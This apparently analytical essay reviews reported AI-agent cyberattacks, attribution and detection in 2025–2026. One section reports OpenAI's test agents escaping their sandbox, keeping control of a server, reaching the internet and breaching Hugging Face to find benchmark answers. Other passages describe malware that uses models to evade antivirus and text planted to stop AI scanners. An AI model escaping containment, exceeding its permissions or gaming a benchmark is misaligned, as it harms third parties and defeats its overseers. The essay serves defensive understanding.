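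The 11 minutes run from when the agents began to map the program's functions to when they could write files. This excludes the search for a promising target, the many hours of failure elsewhere, and everything that came after. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* notes that the agents gained full control of the server only later. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in 11 minutes is still remarkably fast, even in a specialised program that probably had far less scrutiny than curl or Firefox.

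CJ Moses, who leads security at Amazon, stresses that the agents worked fast and without a break. In Greig's account, Moses warns that such an agent can finish before many security teams have manually assessed an alert. That fits the successful attack, but the 16-hour failure was much slower, averaging one action every six and a half minutes. A competent human hacker could easily have matched that pace for a while, though not for 16 hours straight.

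Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, warning or mention of it in the project's records or in vulnerability databases. That is a good argument, though another attacker could have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret. Amazon told the maintainers, who published an advisory. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA has added the flaw to its list and that the US government has told its agencies to patch it.

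The attacker also got into a second university. Greig writes that the attacker used the same flaw there, but according to Bureau of AI, Amazon inferred this. The operator had directed the agents into the second network through an existing connection, so the logs apparently did not record the break-in. A person may have carried out the break-in.

Amazon attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a "Chinese-nexus" actor. The operator wrote in Simplified Chinese and had set the clock to China Standard Time. Amazon doesn't identify a group or say that the Chinese government was involved, and it declined to name the universities or their country.

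Other people use Cairn too. According to Greig, the security company Gambit Security found a financially motivated group using it to break into online retailers. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attacks with Cairn on targets that would interest an intelligence service, and Google saw the tool in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Since anyone can download Cairn, finding it on a server is almost no help in identifying who put it there.

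### ARTEX

The same is true of ARTEX, another open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. These are attacks that an organisation normally commissions on its own systems to find weaknesses. In autumn 2026, attackers used ARTEX in real attacks so often that the FBI issued an advisory. According to Greig, the FBI warned in mid-November that ARTEX could turn any large language model into a hacking tool and "automate multiple phases of cyber intrusions at machine speed".

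Because ARTEX works with any model, an attacker who loses an account with one AI company can switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one. A weaker model may be good enough, since many intrusions don't require a difficult exploit.

The security company CrowdStrike found that an attacker had used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions. Greig reports that Japanese financial institutions were also targeted. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers CrowdStrike's findings and those of the Russian security company Kaspersky on ARTEX and a similar system called CyberStrikeAI. It describes the hackers as "Chinese-linked", but CrowdStrike's title for the South Korean case refers to an "unknown threat actor".

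The evidence that a state was involved is stronger in another ARTEX case. According to Greig, Microsoft said Chinese state-backed hackers had used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. An intruder in such a company may be able to reach its customers, which makes it an attractive target for spies, but also for criminals.

Criminals use ARTEX. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's worldwide network of decoy systems received requests from ARTEX agents that contained part of the agents' working memory. Moses describes the campaigns behind these requests as cybercrime. Greig adds that the campaigns included attempts to steal access to AI models and attacks on cryptocurrency exchanges.

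On 30 October, Google and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), a long guide to defending against such systems. The guide treats ARTEX as one of several similar frameworks, so preparing only for ARTEX would not make a defender much safer.

### State-linked or Chinese-speaking?

Headlines often treat a hacker's language as proof that a government was involved, although it proves no more in these cases than the Russian comments did in Google's November case. Hunt.io described its attackers as Chinese-speaking, for example, and Security Arsenal's headline turned them into "China-linked". In the cases that involve agents, the companies' own attributions differ a good deal:

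| Case | Reported by | Attribution | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Chinese state-sponsored, later "suspected" | A handful of about 30 targets breached |
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic | Russian, consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Mail stolen from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-10007 | Anthropic | Chinese-speaking, no sponsor named | At least three organisations breached |
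| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Dream, via Security Arsenal | Suspected China-linked | Data stolen, accounts taken over |
| Kuomintang archives, Indonesian ministry | Hunt.io, via Security Arsenal | Chinese-speaking | Unclear |
| Universities, Cairn | Amazon, via Greig | "Chinese-nexus", moderate confidence | Two universities breached |
| South Korean finance, ARTEX | CrowdStrike, via Greig | Unknown | Unclear |
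| ConnectWise, ARTEX | Microsoft, via Greig | Chinese state-backed | Attack on a software supplier |

Only the first and last of these cases come with a plain statement that a government was behind the attack, and Anthropic later softened its statement about the first. The link to a government is nearly as strong in the Russian case because of what the hackers stole.

Two clues in the Cairn case, the use of Simplified Chinese and China Standard Time, together make an operator in mainland China fairly likely, unless someone planted them. People in mainland China normally write in Simplified Chinese, but so do many people in Singapore and Malaysia. China Standard Time is the same as the time in Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia. The clues don't help to determine whether the operator was an intelligence officer, a contractor, a criminal or a student.

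Investigators need other evidence to link the person to a government. They may recognise servers or malware from an earlier operation they have already tied to a state, or find instructions or payments from an official. If they find neither, they can ask who would want the stolen data. This works well for Ukrainian military correspondence but badly for a university server, because universities hold both research that spies want and personal data that criminals can sell.

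Investigators also used to take a complicated operation against many victims as a sign of a state, because few others could afford the skilled staff. Anthropic argues that this inference no longer works. Its September report describes campaigns by a lone political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator that would each have required many skilled people a year earlier. If Anthropic is right, AI has made it harder to tell which operations belong to states, and some of the cases in the table may eventually change category.

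### The United States and its allies

The United States regards all the governments in these cases as adversaries, but other governments may also use AI to break into networks.

American and allied services break into networks. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, and the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA intrusions in many countries. These services also have access to the best models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, some of which were already using it. Anthropic listed interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysts among its strengths.

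A month later the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security, including warfighting. The department includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Neither announcement described a hacking operation. They show that the agencies can get the models, but not whether their hackers use them to write exploits, to sort stolen documents or only to protect American networks.

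The gap in the record comes from who does the reporting. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are American companies that sell to the US government. Their misuse reports describe customers who broke the rules and usually had their accounts closed. An American agency that uses a model under contract isn't breaking the rules, and if it runs the model on classified computers, the company's investigators probably can't see what it does. An employee who did know could not legally publish it.

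The remaining source of evidence is the victims. China publicly accuses the NSA of intrusions, as it did in October 2025 over one at its National Time Service Center. These accusations are at least as hard for outsiders to check as Anthropic's reports, because the Chinese government has an obvious interest in making them and chooses what evidence to release. Other researchers can more easily compare reports from Western security companies, but those companies have few customers inside Chinese or Russian government networks.

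Some state use of AI may also go unseen because it happens through private companies. Anthropic lists commercial spyware vendors among those it caught misusing Claude, and such vendors sell to governments, including democratic ones. A police force or intelligence service could exploit a flaw that a vendor found with AI, without using a model itself.

Public evidence about America's adversaries is also limited, for a different reason. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers have begun to run AI inside their victims' cloud systems, using the victims' computing power and letting outside companies see less of what they do. Hackers who work this way won't appear in a report about closed accounts. The published cases therefore probably over-represent people who used a monitored commercial model or who, like the Cairn operator,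 were careless with their own server.

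## Does AI make intruders easier or harder to notice?

AI agents work fast and try many things, so they tend to leave many traces. Those traces only protect the victim if someone acts on them before the agents have finished. Thieves who need a few hours can often succeed despite leaving many traces, but spies who want to read a ministry's mail for months need to leave few. Most of the public evidence is about quick operations.

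### exploit_agent

Google described a noisy attack in November 2026. Its researchers found an AI system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server that its operators had left open to the internet. The system used several language models, some from leading AI companies and some run locally. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. Once it identified what a patch fixed, it wrote an exploit and ran it automatically.

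Google believes this was the first attack that AI ran from end to end. Two months earlier, the company had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. The server held data from victims, and the operators seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not link the Russian-speaking operators to any state. Criminals attack such websites, though a spy might also want a newspaper's files. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026).

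Otto writes that such tools trade stealth for speed. Google thinks they are easier to detect for now because agents that act without restrictions leave many traces. Some of the agents' exploits also fail, and a failed attempt can show up in the victim's logs without gaining the attacker anything. The Cairn agents' thousands of failed login attempts had the same drawback. Google expects the tools to improve and become harder to detect.

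It is less clear that the noise gave exploit_agent away. Riley and Matthews both describe Google finding it on the open server, and neither mentions a victim reporting an attack. The operators probably didn't need much secrecy. A system that attacks whichever websites are slow to patch can lose one victim and move on to the next, but a spy who wants a particular ministry's mail may not get a second chance.

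### Finished before anyone responds

In September 2026, Google described an attack in which AI agents stole thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours. Mandiant's investigators traced it to someone who was probably after money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents scanned, stole credentials and handled errors without an operator.

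According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the six hours included the break-in, the planning and the building of the system. SiliconANGLE's account is unclear on whether the six hours began before or after the break-in. Either way, the operation lasted a small fraction of the nine days that Mandiant's clients typically took to discover an intruder themselves.

The agents' traffic came from the victim's own internet addresses, so a defender who judged connections only by their source would have had little reason to suspect it. The same fast attack can therefore be easy or hard to notice, depending on what the defender looks at.

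Some steps of an intrusion can now take minutes. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that companies use to manage printing. Days later, another campaign used the same flaws against hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits written by language models. Riley reports that in one case the attackers gained administrator control of the victim's Windows network within minutes of first getting in. This was one case out of hundreds, so its speed may not be typical.

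Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee says that agents now "achieve objectives in seconds and minutes" (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Information Age, 2026). Her colleague John Hultquist expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to SiliconANGLE.

A state could do the same when it wants one particular thing. Suppose the fisheries ministry's security staff work Monday to Friday, and the neighbour's agents break in at six on a Friday evening. By midnight they have copied the mail archive and set off a hundred alerts. The staff read the alerts on Monday morning and understand what happened within an hour. Because they discovered the intrusion in less than three days, it looks like a success for the defenders in the statistics, even though the agents had already copied the archive.

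The noise still has a drawback for the neighbour. The ministry now knows that someone has read its treaty plans and can change them before the negotiation starts. It will also close the way in, so the neighbour won't see the new plans. In the slower version of this operation, the neighbour read the ministry's mail for eight months and the ministry had no reason to change anything.

### The Hugging Face breach

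In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No state was involved. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could write exploits, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the benchmark's answers. The case is unusually informative about detection because both Hugging Face and OpenAI have published dates.

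| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff let the test continue. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity crashes an internal server they have taken over. OpenAI investigates and shuts it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts off their access. |
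| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to new activity in its research network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents probably attacked Hugging Face. |

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before the June alert.

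Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in about two days, faster than Mandiant's overall median of 14 days. By then, the agents had already gained administrator control of several clusters (groups of servers that work as one system), which took them under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts with revealing the break-in. But the company's later technical report, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, described failures in its defences. Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the company's systems did not connect them and rated their severity too low.

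Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection, but late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a person within minutes, any day of the week, which suggests the weekend was part of the problem. The agents left plenty of evidence, and a faster response might have stopped them on the first day.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. It had fewer than 17,600 chances to catch them, because many of the actions took place before the agents had entered its systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from the agents' own logs on a server outside its network and then matched them with its own records.

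The agents took 1,135 of these actions on 10 July, when they were mostly looking around, and 7,677 the next day, when they got in. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical report, found that the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. So agents don't always make as much noise as they can. But the agents' operators had not sent them to spy on anyone, so the breach is weak evidence of how quiet an agent could be if a state wanted it to be.

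### What the AI company can see

A hacker who uses a commercial AI model has to hide from both the victim and the model's provider. The provider can keep a record of every request, and hackers sometimes include details that expose their operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group described an Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, that asked Gemini for help with a program for controlling hacked machines. The program contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google used both to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

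A provider's records are only useful if someone examines them in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own machines, and OpenAI had received two alerts about similar behaviour before the attack. It still took OpenAI about 12 days from the agents' escape onto the internet to work out what they had done, and it managed this partly because Hugging Face had already announced the breach. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the agents' records and found that the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions.

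That result is encouraging for monitoring but easy to overrate. OpenAI chose records it already knew contained an attack, so the exercise does not show how often the system would flag ordinary work by mistake. A state's hackers would also be harder to spot than these agents, because they can mix malicious requests with innocent ones or present them as legitimate security testing.

Hackers who run an open-weight model themselves leave no such records. But if they run it inside a hacked cloud system, the victim pays for the computing power and may notice. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6508, an alleged Chinese group, is suspected of running a model this way.

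Attackers who run AI on a company's cloud account can leave the company with a large bill. Matthews describes some companies that faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. An accountant could spot such an intrusion without knowing anything about security. A group that ran a small model only occasionally would cost its victim much less, and Google has not published what UNC6508's use cost anyone.

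### Malware that consults a model

Traditional antivirus software recognises malware by its signature, a pattern of code known from earlier copies. A language model can write new code that does the same job but may not match any known signature. Several malware programs now also consult a model while they are running.

PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google found in June 2025, prompts Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One version was designed to do this every hour. The program shows that attackers want to use AI this way, but it was unfinished, so it doesn't show that the method works. In one version, its author had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, and Google saw no ability to break into a device or network. Google did not identify the author, though the file names were typical of criminals seeking money.

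PROMPTSTEAL is the better-supported case because a state used it against real targets. Google attributes it to APT28, a Russian government-backed group that used it against Ukraine in 2025. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program poses as an image generator. While the victim uses it, the program queries a language model for commands that collect documents and information about the computer, then runs those commands and sends the results to the hackers.

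The commands are therefore not stored in the program, where a scanner might recognise them. But the requests to the model are stored there, and they describe in plain English what the program is supposed to steal. Once investigators had a copy, they could read its purpose from these requests. They could also help a scanner recognise further copies.

PROMPTSTEAL also depends on an outside service. It uses one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which it reaches through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access keys. Hackers who run an open-weight model themselves leave no records with a provider, but here Hugging Face could have kept records of the requests and blocked the keys. A careful administrator in Ukraine might also have wondered why an office computer was contacting an AI service, though such contact stands out less every year as more ordinary programs use these services.

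A third program, PROMPTSPY, infects Android phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that it sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini returns the place to tap. Its developers first used this to keep the malware running, so AI helps the intruder stay on the phone. PROMPTSPY also resists removal with ordinary code that works without AI. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected to it, and found no apps containing it in its official store. The operators can send PROMPTSPY new Gemini keys remotely, which suggests that they expected Google to cut them off.

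AI can also write filler code that makes malware look harmless. Suspected Russian hackers used two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. CANFAIL contains blocks of code that do nothing useful, which the model that wrote them labelled as unused in its comments. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. These oddities helped Google's analysts understand the programs, but the analysts could see them only after someone had found a copy.

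New code still has to do something, such as read documents or send them to an unfamiliar server, and endpoint detection software looks for such behaviour instead of known files. Elastic, which sells this software, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour that the agents showed at Hugging Face. Elastic made this claim after learning what the agents had done, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the claim fits Hugging Face's experience, since the company's tools did produce signals and the company failed to recognise their importance.

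Behaviour-based rules help less against a group like Volt Typhoon, whose activity looks like an administrator's. But such a group also gains little from a model that writes new malware, because it uses hardly any malware.

### AI that sorts the alerts

Large organisations get far more alerts than their staff can read, and most of them are harmless. A language model can read them all, discard those with an innocent explanation and group the rest. Some systems also search for intruders without waiting for an alert. They propose explanations for unusual events and look for evidence for and against each one.

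Hugging Face's experience is among the best field evidence so far. Besides sorting the alerts, the company had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after the attack. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The agents at OpenAI had scrambled much of their data, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators recovered the rest after working out how to unscramble the data.

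The providers of the first models that Hugging Face tried had safeguards that blocked the work, because it involved real attack code and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Some attackers have begun trying to obstruct AI defenders. SiliconANGLE describes malware containing text that was probably meant to stop AI scanners from examining it.

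Controlled trials have had mixed results. Even the more advanced monitoring on AISI's copy of its own platform flagged only some of the agents' activity. One of the defending models that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested detected the attacker quickly but then locked itself out. Being able to notice an intruder doesn't mean a defender can remove it, and mistakes during removal can themselves cause an outage.

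Judging a system that sorts alerts requires knowing what share of real intrusions it misses and what share of harmless events it flags. Hugging Face's disclosure gives neither rate. Even a low rate of false alarms matters a great deal because real intrusions are rare.

Suppose a network produces 10,000 alerts a day. An AI system passes 95 percent of the real ones on to a person, along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. A fast agent causes 200 alerts in one day. A quiet spy causes three in a month. The last row shows the same spy when the system passes on only 0.1 percent of the harmless alerts:

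| Intruder | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent, one day | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| Quiet spy, one month | About 3 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Quiet spy, one month, better system | About 3 | 300 | 1% |

The staff would find the fast agent hard to miss, at least if they are at work that day. The quiet spy's three alerts are lost among 3,000 false ones, about 100 a day. With the better system, the staff have to check only ten alerts a day and might well catch the spy if they are careful. Better sorting helps much more against quiet intruders than against noisy ones, because even a mediocre system would find the noisy ones.

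The example favours the defenders because it assumes that the system recognises a quiet spy's alerts as reliably as an agent's, although a spy who behaves like an administrator is harder to recognise. Real systems can make up for some of this by connecting related alerts, which works best when the alerts come close together, as they did at Hugging Face. Three alerts spread over several months are harder to connect, and where logs are kept for only 90 days, the first may be gone before the third arrives.

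Many edge devices keep few logs, which leaves AI little to analyse. An AI defender might still notice odd traffic from such a device if another machine records it. If none does, a better model would not help, and the organisation would gain more from collecting the missing logs.

### Months of quiet access

No public case shows AI keeping an intruder hidden in a victim's network for months. The attacks in which the agents' actions are best documented were short. The Cairn operation lasted about 48 hours, the credential theft took under six hours, and the agents were in Hugging Face's systems for about two days.

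A few cases come closer. The AI workflows that rebuilt malware in the Russian campaign against Ukraine could help hackers stay longer, but rebuilding malware isn't the same as managing access to one network for months. GTG-1002 apparently left its longer operations to other teams, which may not have used AI. Google links UNC6508 to a years-long campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions. The group's suspected use of AI inside hacked clouds is a more recent discovery, and nothing published suggests that AI kept the campaign going.

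The agents in OpenAI's tests also kept control of an internal server for more than a week, from 26 June until OpenAI shut it down on 5 July. The alert on 27 June could have ended their access after a day, but staff had decided to let the test continue. An outside spy would have had to break in first and could not have counted on staff treating an alert as part of a test. The agents' own activity later crashed the server, which shows how an agent that keeps working at full speed can end its own access.

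AI agents do not have to work at that speed. A state could have them do very little for long periods, without the boredom that affects human operators. But an agent that does little loses most of its advantage over people, because checking occasionally that access still works, as Volt Typhoon did, takes little human labour. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI makes it easier for criminals to start hacking.

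AI probably saves spies more work after they have stolen data than before. If they steal eight months of a ministry's email, someone has to read it, translate it and pick out the few messages that matter. A model can do this on the spies' own computers, where the victim cannot see it. An operation can therefore rely heavily on AI for months without becoming any easier or harder to notice.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no state has managed this, because capable agents are so new. If a campaign began in mid-April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and stayed hidden for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, it would be discovered in mid-May 2027.

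## How did the known cases come to light?

Investigators have found AI-assisted operations in a few ways, such as when an AI company notices misuse of its own model or someone comes across a server the attackers left unsecured. Each route reveals a particular kind of attacker, so the known cases are a poor sample of what states do.

| Operation | How it came to light | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|
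| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | AI provider's monitoring | Start date not published |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | AI provider's monitoring | Not published |
| GTG-10007, search for flaws | AI provider's monitoring | Not published |
| Universities, Cairn | Server left open | 2 days |
| exploit_agent | Server left open | Not published |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, China | Server left open | Not published |
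| Theft of cloud credentials | Investigation of the victim's systems | Not published |
| Hugging Face | Victim's own alerts | About 2 days |
| PROMPTSPY | Malware sample | Not published |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Malware samples | Not published |
| ARTEX campaigns | Decoy systems | Not published |
| Criminals' zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Google's own search, method not published | Not published |
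| Taiwanese government | Not published | Not published |

Few companies publish how long an attack went on before they discovered it. Anthropic dates its discovery of GTG-1002 to mid-September 2025 but doesn't say when the campaign began. *SecBlog Weekly 013* (Reed, 2026) dates the start of the Cairn attacks to 8 September 2026 and Amazon's discovery of the server to 10 September. Hugging Face also took about two days to discover the attack on its systems. Two cases are far too few to compare with Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. OpenAI's own agents caused one of them, and nobody has established that a government was behind the other.

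Companies often publish their findings months after discovering an attack. Amazon described the Cairn attacks 71 days after it found the server, and Anthropic took about two months to announce GTG-1002. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes operations from as far back as December 2025. A campaign that a company discovered this October could easily still be secret.

### What each route misses

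An AI company can monitor only its own models, so it may see only a small part of an operation. In the Zhuhai case, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking hacker ran automated attacks through DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and tried several others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and the company had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign when Unit 42 contacted it. But the automated attacks ran on DeepSeek, so OpenAI's records probably contained little about them.

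Some hackers use access keys stolen from an AI company's customers, so their requests appear under the customers' names. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks.

Monitoring also works best on heavy users. Anthropic says it eventually detected GTG-1002's attack because the activity was sustained. A spy who asks a model for help once a week leaves the company much less activity to notice.

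Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 percent had used Claude to develop malware or other tools, while only 6.5 percent had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The difference may arise because hackers mostly want help with preparation, or because Anthropic finds preparation easier to recognise. The study covers only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew enough about to classify, so the percentages may not hold even for the other banned accounts.

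Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Open servers are more likely to expose careless groups than careful ones. Suppose 100 groups use AI to hack, and ten of them are careless. If each careless group has a 50 percent chance of being found through an open server, and each careful group has a 2 percent chance, investigators would find on average five careless groups and about two careful ones. Nearly three quarters of the known groups would be careless, although only a tenth of all groups are. If careless groups are also less skilled, the failures that Amazon saw on the Cairn server would make AI-assisted hackers look less capable than they are.

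In the Zhuhai case, the hacker's AI agent opened a file server in the wrong folder while carrying out a command, exposing target lists, exploit code and logs to the internet. The hacker had otherwise been fairly careful. Unit 42 considers such mistakes a new risk for attackers who rely on agents. If they are common, operations that use AI heavily will be easier to find than those that use it lightly.

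When a victim calls in investigators, they can study what happened on the victim's network, but the attacker may have used AI elsewhere. An exploit looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a model found the flaw. GTG-10007 tested its exploits on copies of the products in its own laboratory, and we know AI was involved because the group used Claude. If it had used an open-weight model, a government that caught the group in one of its appliances would have seen a zero-day exploit and might never have suspected AI. Mandiant recognised AI in the theft of cloud credentials, probably because the attacker's agents ran on the victim's own systems.

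Malware samples reveal the use of AI only when somebody finds a copy and it contains a sign of AI. The first analysis can also miss part of what the AI does. Early reports on PROMPTSPY, phone malware discovered by the security company ESET, focused on how AI kept it running. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that its developers had apparently designed the AI component to carry out other tasks on the phone too.

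Decoys like Amazon's attract attackers who scan the internet for anything vulnerable, but a spy who wants one ministry's email has no reason to connect to them.

### How investigators infer AI's part

The best evidence is a record of someone's prompts to a model and the model's output. The provider normally has such a record, and attackers sometimes leave one on an open server. Malware that contains its prompts to a model, such as PROMPTSTEAL, is nearly as good. In other cases, investigators rely on indirect signs such as speed and style.

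Anthropic estimated from the speed of GTG-1002's requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the group's tactical work. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than anyone could type. That is convincing evidence that the attack ran largely automatically, but it is less clear how the speed and number of requests translate into a percentage of the work, and Anthropic published no calculation.

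For a victim, an attack's speed is weaker evidence of AI use, because ordinary scanning programs sent many requests per second long before language models existed.

Style is the other common clue. Model-written code tends to include more explanation than a hacker would write, as in CANFAIL's comments. Google relied mainly on style in its best-known case.

### The criminals' zero-day exploit

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that well-known criminal groups had been planning together to attack many systems. Their exploits included a script for a zero-day in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web browser. The script bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Google had "high confidence" that AI was involved in both finding the flaw and turning it into an exploit.

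The script had textbook-like formatting, an invented severity score, long explanatory notes and detailed help menus. The score is an odd thing for criminals to include because it mainly helps defenders decide what to fix first, though it might also impress a buyer.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

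Suppose hackers have 100 zero-days, 10 found by AI and 90 by people. They have a model write the exploits for all 10 of the AI-found flaws and for half of the others. Investigators would then see 55 exploits in a model's style, but AI would have found the flaw behind only 10 of them, or 18 percent. As hackers use AI for more of their ordinary programming, an exploit's style becomes weaker evidence of whether AI or a person found the flaw.

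Google's other argument was based on the kind of flaw, a mistake in logic. The programmer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the tool's own rule about two-factor authentication. Fuzzers and static analysers usually miss such mistakes, but a language model or an experienced human reviewer can catch them. This makes it more likely that AI found the flaw but doesn't rule out a person, so I am less confident that AI helped with the discovery than that it helped with the writing.

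Google also said it didn't believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. Google gave no reasons, but unlike outsiders, it can search Gemini's records.

Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and disrupt the operation, and it says this "may have prevented" the mass attack. That caution is appropriate, since Google doesn't say how it got the exploits, which tool was affected or whether the criminals had already tried the script on anyone. The script also worked only for someone with a valid username and password, which would have limited a mass attack.

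This case probably came to light partly because the hackers were criminals. Google's John Hultquist explains in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that criminals often use zero-days quickly and against many victims at once. They have to reveal themselves to extort money, so they can't expect to use a zero-day for long. Spies can use the same kind of exploit against a few targets without revealing themselves. So although criminals had the first known AI-built zero-day exploit, that is little evidence that states didn't have one earlier.

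### When investigators have the logs

In the Cairn case, the logs on the open server showed that the agents had chosen the steps themselves, so Amazon didn't need to study anyone's programming style.

The Zhuhai logs show that the AI agent on the server did less than the overall results might suggest. The hacker tried to attack more than 460 targets, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 traced every confirmed success to the hacker's manual work. In the session Unit 42 recovered, from 7 May 2026, the agent chose its own targets and tried flaws in two products, but didn't break into any systems.

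But the logs may also leave out some of AI's work, so an investigator could underestimate its part as well as overestimate it. The hacker had given OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, access to folders of exploit code, and Unit 42 noticed that the folders matched the successful attacks. It couldn't recover any Codex conversations, so AI might have helped write the exploits that the hacker then used by hand.

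News stories can introduce mistakes. Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*, wrote that the invented severity score and other signs had "confirmed" the use of AI in the criminals' exploit and that "the threat was stopped", although Google had claimed neither. Security Unlocked attributed the exploit to UNC2814, a Chinese espionage group, and said the group had used Gemini. Google had discussed that group elsewhere in the same report, in connection with its interest in router software. A count of state operations based on such articles would include one that, as far as anybody knows, never happened.

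### The companies behind the reports

The companies that publish most of the evidence often also use their reports to advertise. Unit 42 recommends its parent company's products at the beginning and end of its account of the Zhuhai hacker. Google's short post *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the criminals' exploit and promoted two of the company's AI tools for defenders.

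An interest in selling something can affect a report's conclusions without making the report false. Unit 42 writes that the hacker's set-up confirms "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", even though the agent never got into a target. It also credits the agent with doing "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis" in minutes. The agent had surveyed how widely ten families of products were in use, picked about 100 addresses from a list of 25,209, and checked roughly 40 of them. Hundreds of hours seems far too high an estimate for a person doing the same work.

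Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". We can learn from them what some hackers can do with AI, but not how often hackers do it or how well the average attempt goes.

The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic keeps publishing claims "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions. The complaint is fair for GTG-1002, for which Anthropic published no technical traces, but less so for the September report, which includes them for several groups. Anthropic also points out that in July, two months before that report, Microsoft had described how the Russian group attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi. This supports the account of the hotel attacks, though Anthropic doesn't say whether Microsoft had noticed any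 use of AI.

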